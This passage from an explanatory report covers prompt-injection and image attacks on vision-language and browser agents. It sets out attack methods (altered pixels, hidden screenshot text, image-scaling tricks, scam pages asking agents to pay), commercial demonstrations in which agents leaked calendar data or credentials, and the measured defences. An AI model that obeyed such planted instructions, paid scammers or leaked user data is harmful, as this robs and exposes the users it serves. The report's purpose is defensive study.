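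Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, achieved a similar effect with a patch in the camera's view, without needing to know the model's architecture or the type of robot arm. They tested this in simulation and report that their defence reversed much of the attack's effect.

### What ordinary safeguards would still prevent

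None of these studies reports results for a vehicle or robot with a separate collision-avoidance system. Such a system measures distances with radar, laser or ultrasonic sensors and brakes without input from the VLM, so text on a sign can't affect it. It would probably have stopped the robot car in the CHAI experiment from hitting the one in front, and it should still detect a truck that ADVEDM has hidden from the VLM. Limits on a robot arm's speed and force would also still apply. Ling and colleagues note that VLMs are generally too slow for safety-critical control of a car and mostly play a supporting role, which leaves emergency braking to other systems.

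Collision avoidance doesn't prevent wrong actions that involve no collision. A drone can follow the wrong car at a safe distance, and a robot can put medicine in the wrong box. If the model detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car may brake hard in front of the traffic behind it, and a system designed to prevent forward collisions won't stop it from braking. Distance sensors also can't read a "road closed" sign or see the colour of a traffic light, so a car that misses either may be in a dangerous place before there is anything in front of it to detect. A drone's sensors might detect debris on a roof as the drone lands, but in an emergency it may not have enough power left to fly anywhere else.

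## Why do published success rates differ so much?

Published success rates for attacks on vision-language agents range from 0% to 100%, and a single experiment can produce both, depending on what counts as success. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed altered images on web pages to make agents run harmful commands. One agent wrote the attacker's command every time but never did the intended damage, so the attack's success rate was 100% measured by the text and 0% measured by the damage.

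### One attack, three success rates

The attacker in AgentHijack controls one image on a page that the agent visits during an ordinary computer task. The researchers computed each image using the weights of the model under attack. They let colour values change by up to about 32 steps out of 255, four times the common limit. They combined 15 attacker goals, such as copying the user's private login key or deleting a folder, with two web pages and four user tasks, and ran the resulting 120 cases on five agents, for 600 in total.

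One study measured success at three points. The model wrote the attacker's command in full in 507 of 600 cases (84.5%). The agent's software recognised the output as the intended action in 282 cases (47.0%). In 122 cases (20.3%), the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a key copied to the attacker's folder.

The last figure is the lowest because an attack can fail at any stage before it. If every success at one stage was also a success at the stage before, the losses multiply:

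$$\frac{507}{600} \times \frac{282}{507} \times \frac{122}{282} = 84.5\% \times 55.6\% \times 43.3\% = 20.3\%$$

Some models surrounded the command with explanations or produced fragments that the software couldn't use. Others kept inspecting the page or went back to the user's task. Even when the software accepted the command, the agent sometimes typed it into the wrong window or did the steps in the wrong order.

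The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may have another cause. Liu and colleagues list the text measure among their online results but elsewhere describe it as offline. A live page can crop, compress or shift the image, which may spoil the attack before the software has anything to read.

| Model | Wrote the command | Software accepted it | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 67% | 56% |
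| Aguvis-7B | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71% | 43% | 14% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79% | 50% | 7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25% | 0% |

UI-TARS often clicked in the wrong place or drifted off task, so its 0% doesn't mean that it resisted the attack. Cao and colleagues also found that their attacks misled a UI-TARS model, but it wasn't capable enough to finish the attacker's tasks. A more capable agent with the same weakness could do more harm.

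The image's position mattered too. In a separate check, the model wrote the command in 11 of 12 tests with the image at the position the researchers had trained it for, and in none of 96 tests at eight nearby positions. An attacker who can't control the page layout would probably succeed much less often than in the main results.

For other attacks, the success rate falls less between the early steps and the final result. In the WebMirage experiments by Han and colleagues, SeeAct clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. After the click, the attacker only needed the agent to continue the user's task. But earlier image attacks rarely succeeded when the same researchers counted only clicks that the browser carried out.

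### Where researchers draw the line

A strict definition of success can hide harm. Zhang and colleagues, whose AdaptiveVPI benchmark separates three levels of harm, tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B against VPI-Bench's pop-ups. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 98.8% of 171 runs and completed it in 35.1%. When the task was only to upload a file, the agent completed it in 59 of 63 runs. When it also had to delete or edit a file, it completed the task in 1 of 108 runs, although it submitted the attacker's form in at least 106. A definition that requires the whole task to be completed counts nearly all of these 108 runs as failures, even if the form contained a user's private file.

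A loose definition of success that counts any engagement with an attack can overstate how often attackers achieve their goals, such as stealing a password. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. Engagement still matters, because it can lead an agent to a page with more attacks on it.

Researchers also differ on which runs to include. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein left out runs in which the agent declined to choose a product or gave an answer their software couldn't read. These were usually under 2% of runs, so leaving them out probably had little effect on the success rate. In AgentHijack, unreadable answers count as failed attacks and explain many of the failures.

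When success is harder to check automatically, researchers often use a language model as a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes can make two equally vulnerable models look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

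$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

A judge that decides whether attacks succeeded can report different success rates for two models even when the true rates are the same and it is equally accurate on both. Suppose half the attacks on each model succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed attacks on the first model as successes, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed attacks on the second model as successes, it reports 46%.

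Success rates can vary widely depending on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same eight text attacks in three ways and got average success rates of 68.3%, 26.8% and 20.0%. One attack scored 52.7% under one procedure and 6.7% under another. The ranking of the attacks also changed, so a team could make its own method look best by choosing a favourable judge.

### The user's task and the clean baseline

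An attack may fail only because the agent never needed to read it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes this flaw in WASP, a set of attacks on web agents. A user asks the agent to post a particular comment on a software issue whose description contains the attack, and the agent can do so without reading the description. The researchers therefore changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description.

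The user's task can also make an attack easier. All four user tasks in AgentHijack required the agent to open a terminal (a window for typing commands), which was also the first step of the attack. An agent that was only summarising a web page might have been harder to divert.

Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal, and a test that uses only fixed goals can miss attacks that would work. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested recent models with planted instructions. In one set of tasks, attacks with a fixed goal never worked on Kimi K3, even with three attempts. When the researchers instead chose goals that were close to the user's own task and would make its result incorrect, the attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time on the first attempt and 35.3% within three.

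When an agent might do what the attacker wants anyway, a success rate means little unless it is compared with how often the agent does the same thing without the attack. Shopping tests need this baseline because the agent has to choose some product and might pick the attacker's anyway. *On Task, Off Track* excludes actions that the agent also took without the attack.

### One attempt or hundreds

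Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first had 392 attempts per request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single attempt. If one attempt works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent attempts will work 98% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain a large gap.

Researchers sent Llama 2, an older open-weight model, harmful requests without a jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with a setting that made the model's answers more random. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, with a similar number of attempts but a different method of judging whether the model had complied. A sophisticated attack may therefore add little to the success rate achieved by repeating a request.

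The number of attempts can also change which model looks safest. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the first attempt, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise the attack and try up to 64 times, the rate rose to 65% for GPT-5.5 but only 31% for Sonnet 5. Most of GPT-5.5's failures involved attacks that changed its answer. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 81% for those that only had to change the answer.

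### How a 1% risk becomes a 63% risk

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success each time an agent encounters it, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

An attacker who puts an advert in front of 100 agents would have a 63% chance of at least one victim.

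*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which people succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 (about 60 successes) and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect score does not rule out a small chance that an attack will succeed. Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 scenarios of one browser test. If each scenario had involved a single attempt, an attack with a 1% chance of success would still have failed in all 129 about 27% of the time.

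But encounters often aren't independent. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against one agent in ten and never against the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 encounters, there is only about a 10% chance that the attack has succeeded against a randomly chosen agent, because repeating it doesn't work on the other nine. The risk can also be higher than the formula gives if attackers learn from their failures, or if one successful attack changes the agent's memory or settings in a way that makes the next one easier.

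Some of the *BrowseSafe++* results are higher than the simple formula predicts, and others are lower. The third column below shows the predictions, calculated from the first-attempt rates, and the last column shows the actual results.

| Model | First attempt | 64 attempts if independent | Up to 64 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 79% |
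| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

Revising the attack probably explains why three of the models did worse than the formula predicts. Sonnet 5 did much better than predicted, perhaps because most of its tasks were nearly impossible to attack and the early successes came from a few easy ones.

Many agents may also share weaknesses. In 284 of the 1,024 tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven, although the researchers had developed the attacks separately for each. A company that runs several models side by side can't assume that they will fail at different times.

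### Older and smaller models

Many papers test models that companies have since replaced, and results can differ greatly between older and newer models. In *ANGLER*, pop-ups achieved the attacker's goal 42.3% of the time against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across four kinds of attack in the agent's surroundings, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of the attacks of any one kind, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injection, a different kind of attack, still succeeded about a third of the time against both, so a newer model may be safer against one method but not another.

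It's harder to tell how much model size matters. In AgentHijack, the smaller of the two Qwen models caused the damage the attacker intended four times as often as the larger one. But the attack used different images for each model, and the computation that produced them may have worked better on the smaller model.

### Which results can be compared?

The main studies measured success differently, as the table shows. Percentages in the last column are the results each study emphasises, except for AgentHijack, where the figure is the end-to-end rate.

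| Attack or benchmark | System under test | What counts as success | Rate without the attack | Attacker's preparation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | One model response | More than 25 picks in 100 | 14–21% | Up to 20 rounds on the model | 100% |
| PRAC | Whole agent | Agent chooses the product | 21% | Model's weights | 84% |
| WebMirage | Whole agent | Browser clicks the item | 0%, by choice of tasks | Model's weights | 92% |
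| AgentHijack | Whole agent | Computer changes as intended | None seen with harmless images | Model's weights | 20% |
| VPI-Bench | Whole agent | Judges say the agent finished the task | Presumably near 0% | Fixed instructions | 0–100% |
| Repeat-After-Me | One model response | Model calls the right tool with the right details | Presumably near 0% | Up to 1,600 queries | 47–85% |
| AdaptiveVPI | Whole agent with a defence | Agent types into a fake login page, grants permission or requests a file | 0% | Up to 10 rounds on the agent | 92% |

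The safest comparisons are within a single study that keeps the tasks, the models and the definition of success the same. For example, Seip and Hein's shop experiment is a fair comparison of PRAC and TRAP in that shop, but the 84% and 100% in the table do not show which attack is better. The rates for the five AgentHijack models are also roughly comparable because all five were tested on the same 120 cases, though part of the difference may come from the quality of each model's images.

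WebMirage reports a 92% success rate and AgentHijack reports 20%, but this doesn't show that the WebMirage attack is more dangerous. The WebMirage attack needs the agent to make one click of a kind the user already asked for, while the AgentHijack attack needs it to open a terminal and run a command the user never requested. AdaptiveVPI has the same headline rate as WebMirage, but its attack uses readable pop-ups instead of altered pixels and is tested against a defence.

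Attackers in the Repeat-After-Me tests had hundreds of attempts, so their 47% success rate against the most resistant models is comparable only with results from tests that also allowed hundreds. The most useful test for someone choosing between two agents would give both the same tasks and report the attack success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

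## Have these attacks worked against products in use?

Researchers have used pictures to take control of commercial AI products, but only in demonstrations. Scammers have begun to plant instructions for agents on public web pages, mostly as text. Security teams at Google, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler published studies of such pages in 2026, and none confirmed that an agent had lost anyone's money or data.

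### Pictures that hijacked commercial assistants

Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that a malicious page could use this feature to give the assistant orders. They wrote instructions into an image in colours a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet read the words and treated them as part of the user's request, and the assistant began using its browser tools for the attacker.

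The attacker needed to control an image on a page and needed a user to take a screenshot of it. Chaikin and Sahib think Comet may have used text recognition to extract the words from the screenshot before passing them to its model, though they couldn't check because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, the image mainly helped the attacker get past filters on page text. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that one model obeyed commands far more often when they appeared in transcripts of pages than in pictures of them, so using text recognition may have made Comet easier to attack.

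Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. Their post includes no reply from the company. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, so they had a reason to look for faults in Comet. The post also describes an attack on another AI browser, Fellou, that used visible page text and no image. The user only had to ask Fellou to open the page. Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, so hiding them isn't always an advantage.

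Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model, a step that users never see. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on this step. Shrinking combines several pixels into one, so an attacker can prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows readable instructions once shrunk.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded a picture, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking. It could do this because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, with settings that approved every action automatically. According to Trail of Bits, these were the default settings for that connection.

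The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but has to find out how the product shrinks images, and the user has to upload the picture. The method also worked on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and the AI product Genspark. Vertex AI Studio still showed the full-size picture, so even a careful user couldn't have seen the instructions. The post doesn't say how Google responded.

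One of the defences against *Repeat-After-Me*, reducing the image resolution, could expose software to the Trail of Bits attack, which works only if the software shrinks the image.

### Agents that read across websites

Once an attacker's instructions reach an agent, the damage they can do depends on what else the agent can see and use. Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied this in seven AI browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing the contents of another, even when one appears inside the other. For example, an advert on an email site can't read the emails next to it. An agent that reads the whole window can see both, so an attacker who controls the advert may be able to make the agent copy the emails into the advert.

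The researchers tested the browsers by hand in January and February 2026 on websites they built for the purpose. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, appears twice in the table because its Agent Mode can do more than its standard mode.

| Browser agent | Reads embedded content from other sites | Reads passwords displayed as dots | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
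| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

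In the tests shown in the last column, the researchers had told each agent to do what the page said, so Atlas was partly obeying its user when it typed. The agents that refused had faced only a simple attack, and a more sophisticated one might have worked.

The researchers got the agent in Atlas's Agent Mode to pass information from one test site to another. This worked both when the malicious page embedded the other site and when it was embedded in that site, as an advert would be. Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet gave their agents the access this attack needs, but the researchers had no injection that worked on them and hadn't tried to develop one.

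Screenshots seem to be part of the problem. Atlas's Agent Mode and Claude could read embedded content from other websites only where it was visible on the screen, which suggests they were reading it from an image. The same-origin policy limits what a page's code can do, but a screenshot includes every website visible on the screen.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publishing them. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and the makers of Firefox didn't reply. According to the paper, Perplexity hadn't replied either, but a later account from the University of Washington, where both researchers work, says it declined the report. The researchers advise users to avoid these browsers for now. Microsoft partly funded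 the work. Its Edge browser was among the more restricted ones, although Edge's agent was the only one that could freely read tabs from different websites.

OpenAI's objection was fair, since the study mainly shows what an injection could reach if it succeeded. But other researchers soon demonstrated working attacks. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got six AI browsers and browser extensions, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's, to send it test login credentials, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). The attack used a web page that presented the theft as a step in a game and didn't depend on an altered image. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic tried to fix it but failed.

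In August, Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions on a page could take over the agents in five products, including Claude in Chrome, Gemini and Comet. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that some of the companies declined to patch the weakness.

These demonstrations, like the attack that made a live OpenClaw agent run a malicious script, prove that a product can fail. They are weak evidence of how often it would fail, because a demonstration has to work only once.

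### What the developers' own tests show

A developer can run thousands of attacks on its own product, with the safeguards on and off. In November 2025, Anthropic published the results of browser tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
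| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards made little difference, especially for Haiku and Opus. Each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means roughly 30 to 45 successful attacks. The attacker may have eventually succeeded in a much larger share of environments.

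Anthropic's newer models have mostly scored better. In computer-use tests, planted instructions succeeded against Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of single attempts with extended thinking and 20.0% without it, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The rate for Mythos Preview was about 0.4%. In browser tests without safeguards, planted instructions succeeded against Mythos Preview in 1 of 148 cases. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, The Decoder reports.

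The tests changed along with the models, so these figures don't form a single trend. Opus 4.8's attack success rate in the browser without safeguards in May 2026 was about four times the rate for the older Opus 4.5, most likely because Anthropic had started using stronger attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. But it also says the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. That could matter for agents, since many planted instructions are written to look as if they come from someone in charge. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, ten weeks later, so a published rate may soon describe a model that customers no longer use.

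Anthropic's summary of Mythos Preview also compares it with Google's Gemini models on a benchmark called ART. Attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% against Gemini models. Anthropic competes with Google, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason alone.

Google and OpenAI both expect prompt injection to remain a problem. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

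None of these rates measures how often attacks through images succeed. The Mythos 5.1 card reports results for coding, computer use and browser use, but not for images separately. The computer-use results come closest because those agents see only screenshots. But a screenshot can contain an ordinary email, a pop-up or a product photo, and the card doesn't give a separate rate for each.

The low rates and the successful demonstrations can both be accurate, because a developer's test measures resistance only to the attacks it includes, and outside researchers can look for others. In Anthropic's tests in May 2026, safeguards stopped nearly every attack on Opus 4.8. A month later, Claude's browser extension gave test credentials to LayerX.

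### Scam pages that ask agents for money

In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler found real websites designed to make agents pay. One of them, described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, posed as documentation for programming software. Its owner had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding error might find it. Hidden text told the agent it could fix the error by buying a $3 licence or sending a similar amount in cryptocurrency. The payment produced a fake licence key. Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The account had ten projects that linked to similar pages.

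To test whether the scam could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and used no real money. The test shows that these models would pay the scammer if someone gave them that much freedom, but not that anyone has lost money, although Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact".

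The best evidence of losses is the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet. It had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, so they may have come from earlier scams. Card payments would have gone through a separate service and would not appear in the wallet. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler director said the page may have asked for small sums on purpose, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

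Secondhand accounts can easily report an attempted theft as an actual loss. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the two campaigns Zscaler described caused financial losses. Zscaler reported no such losses in its own post.

The second campaign used a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real DeBank, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. An agent that checks a known address before trusting a page would probably have avoided the mistake.

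Both sites hid their instructions from human visitors. The payment site put the hidden text outside the visible area, so a computer-use agent working only from screenshots wouldn't have seen it, but it could have seen the payment request that the site displayed to human programmers.

### How common are planted instructions?

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for typical injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

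Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post doesn't include the number of cases, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

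Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, says that attackers are now actively using planted instructions on the web. Its examples include pages with instructions to buy a subscription, delete a database or recommend a fake betting site. But the team had little information about which attacks had succeeded, so it rated the severity of each one by what the attacker wanted. It rates an instruction to delete a database as critical even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

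One of Unit 42's cases comes close to a malicious image in real use. A scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The page's code also drew some of the text as graphics, which a system could read with text recognition but a filter on ordinary page text might miss. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such a page fooling a working ad reviewer. The target was also a moderation system, so a successful attack would have got a bad advert published rather than emptied a user's account.

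### What would go unrecorded

None of these three studies reports a confirmed case of an image making an agent harm its user. One reason may be that attackers have little need for images. Planted text is easier to produce, and most models follow it more often.

The studies would also have missed many attacks that use images. Google searched the text of web pages, so an instruction that appeared only inside a photo wouldn't have matched. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, where people post many pictures. A pixel perturbation contains no words, so even a search that read the text in every image wouldn't find it.

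A user may have no reason to report an attack. If an agent pays $3 for a worthless licence and then finishes the job, the charge looks like a normal cost. A user who becomes suspicious needs the screenshot the agent saw, because an attack and an ordinary mistake look the same in a log that records only clicks. The website may have changed its pictures by then, and testing the old pictures requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

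## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A developer can try to stop attacks by cleaning the input image, training the model, adding warnings to the prompt, checking each action before it happens, or limiting what the agent can do. These defences use different information, so one may catch an attack that another misses. For example, an altered image that gets past every image filter still has to make the agent click something, and other software can check that click.

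### Cleaning pictures and training on altered ones

Some defences change every image before the model receives it. *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reviews methods that smooth out fine noise, mask suspicious patches or replace the image with a caption. A pixel perturbation depends on many exact values, so ordinary compression can disrupt it. JPEG compression blocked most of the PRAC attack but much less of WebMirage. In the WebMirage tests, it also made agents fail some ordinary tasks. Attackers can partly get around compression by designing their images to survive it.

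Cleaning an image doesn't remove content that a person can see. Readable instructions often survived the simple defences used against *Repeat-After-Me*, and image normalisation removed only part of an attractive photo's advantage.

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the picture. For each training picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, it looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error $L$ as large as possible, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error:

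$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training because the search for the worst change to each image has to be repeated as the model's weights change. Ren and colleagues note that retraining also needs a lot of data. The model may get worse at ordinary pictures, as happened in the tests by McDonald and colleagues. The training also doesn't help against attacks that use a pop-up or a more attractive photo. A business that rents a commercial model can't do this training because it doesn't have the weights.

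### Detectors that inspect the page

A detector examines each page and raises an alarm before the agent acts. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe one that needs only the screenshot and runs without a large model. It first measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, $g$, and calculates how much that value varies across the page:

$$\phi = \text{mean}(g^2) - \big(\text{mean}(g)\big)^2$$

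$\phi$ is 25 if half the pixels have a value of 0 and half have 10, and 0 if they all have 5. SnapGuard flags any page that scores below 4,450, on the premise that malicious content tends to make a page unusually smooth. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

It then extracts the text twice, the second time with near-white areas inverted so that faint words stand out, and looks for requests for a click or a password, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override instructions. The table compares the share of pages it flagged with the share flagged by GPT-4o when prompted to look for attacks.

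| Content | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| VPI-Bench attacks on computer-use agents | 81% | 93% |
| WebInject's pixel changes | 53% | 0% |
| Altered photos | 75% | 4% |
| Altered screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o was better than SnapGuard at detecting attacks that used readable words, but it was nearly useless against altered pixels. SnapGuard detected more kinds of attack and took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o. However, SnapGuard flagged screenshots with altered pixels about as often as harmless ones, so it was no better than guessing at detecting them.

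A false alarm rate of 14% per screenshot also adds up over a task, because an agent takes a new screenshot at almost every step. If the alarms were independent, a harmless task with ten screenshots would trigger at least one 78% of the time ($1 - 0.86^{10}$).

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model that reads the user's task, the screenshot and the page's code. It runs alongside the agent and finishes first, so it adds no delay. The training set had about 178,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Many of the harmless examples had ordinary notices in the places where attacks appeared in the rest, to teach the guard that a pop-up isn't suspicious in itself.

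A guard that reads an attacker's text can also be misled by it. The researchers planted messages to the guard in both the page's code and the screenshot, saying that the page was safe. A version of WARD that hadn't been trained on such messages caught only 17% of the VPI-Bench attacks. After that training, it caught them all.

In the researchers' own tests, WARD stopped every VPI-Bench attack and flagged about 0.25% of 7,605 steps in harmless tasks. At that rate, about 97% of harmless ten-step tasks would finish without an alarm. WARD and VPI-Bench share a lead author, Tri Cao, but Zhang and colleagues later found that WARD also stopped every attack when they tested it on VPI-Bench's pop-ups with a browser-use agent.

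### Warnings and worked examples in the prompt

Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort but usually achieves little. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) found that telling a GPT-4o agent to ignore pop-ups reduced the success of pop-up attacks by only 7.6%, and that warnings made the agent slightly more vulnerable to EIA's hidden form fields.

Adding worked examples to the prompt was much more effective. Each example shows the agent a screenshot, a task and a good response, which lists anything risky or distracting on the page before choosing an action. In some examples the page is harmless, and the response notes that nothing is unusual and carries on. The examples cut the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%, and that of EIA from about 42% to between 3.5% and 17%, depending on the version. They worked best when the risk check came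 before the plan, presumably because a model that has already chosen an action tends to produce reasoning that supports it.

The defence changed the agent's success rate on harmless tasks only slightly, from 40% to 46% in one test environment and from 88% to 85% in another. The main drawback is a longer prompt, since every example includes a screenshot.

But Yang and colleagues wrote separate examples for each kind of attack they tested. Their results show that an agent can learn to recognise a known trick from two or three examples. They are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a trick it hadn't been shown.

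### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to give some instructions more authority than others. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, then the user's message, then anything a tool returns, such as a web page. Training rewards the model for ignoring a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. A related method, structured queries, puts instructions and data in separately marked parts of the input and trains the model to obey only the instruction part.

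Ranking works well when each source arrives separately, but a single screenshot can contain the shop's checkout button, the user's own notes and a stranger's advert, all of which reach the model with the same rank. A computer-use agent also can't ignore all on-screen text, because it has to follow the shop's directions to finish the order. If training makes a model too suspicious, it starts to ignore useful information, as GPT-5 did with nearly all the helpful notices in tests by Chang and colleagues.

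Ranking also applies to commands and not to facts, so it may not stop a model from believing a false label on a product.

Cao and colleagues say that fine-tuned agents remain vulnerable on the web, though the evidence they cite comes from older models. The newest commercial models resist planted instructions much better, probably partly because of their training. But training doesn't guarantee protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that an attacker who can adapt may find wording that the training didn't cover.

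### Checking each action against the task

An action check tests whether the agent's next step makes sense for the user, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, causes no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and could reasonably help complete the task.

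The DeAction system checks each action before the agent carries it out. A quick check first approves anything that is clearly part of the task, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. If there is any doubt, a slower analysis looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do and predicts its consequences, then compares all of this with the task. When DeAction rejects an action, it tells the agent what was wrong, and the agent tries again.

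The table shows the results for three computer-use agents.

| Agent | Attack success, without → with DeAction | Harmless tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

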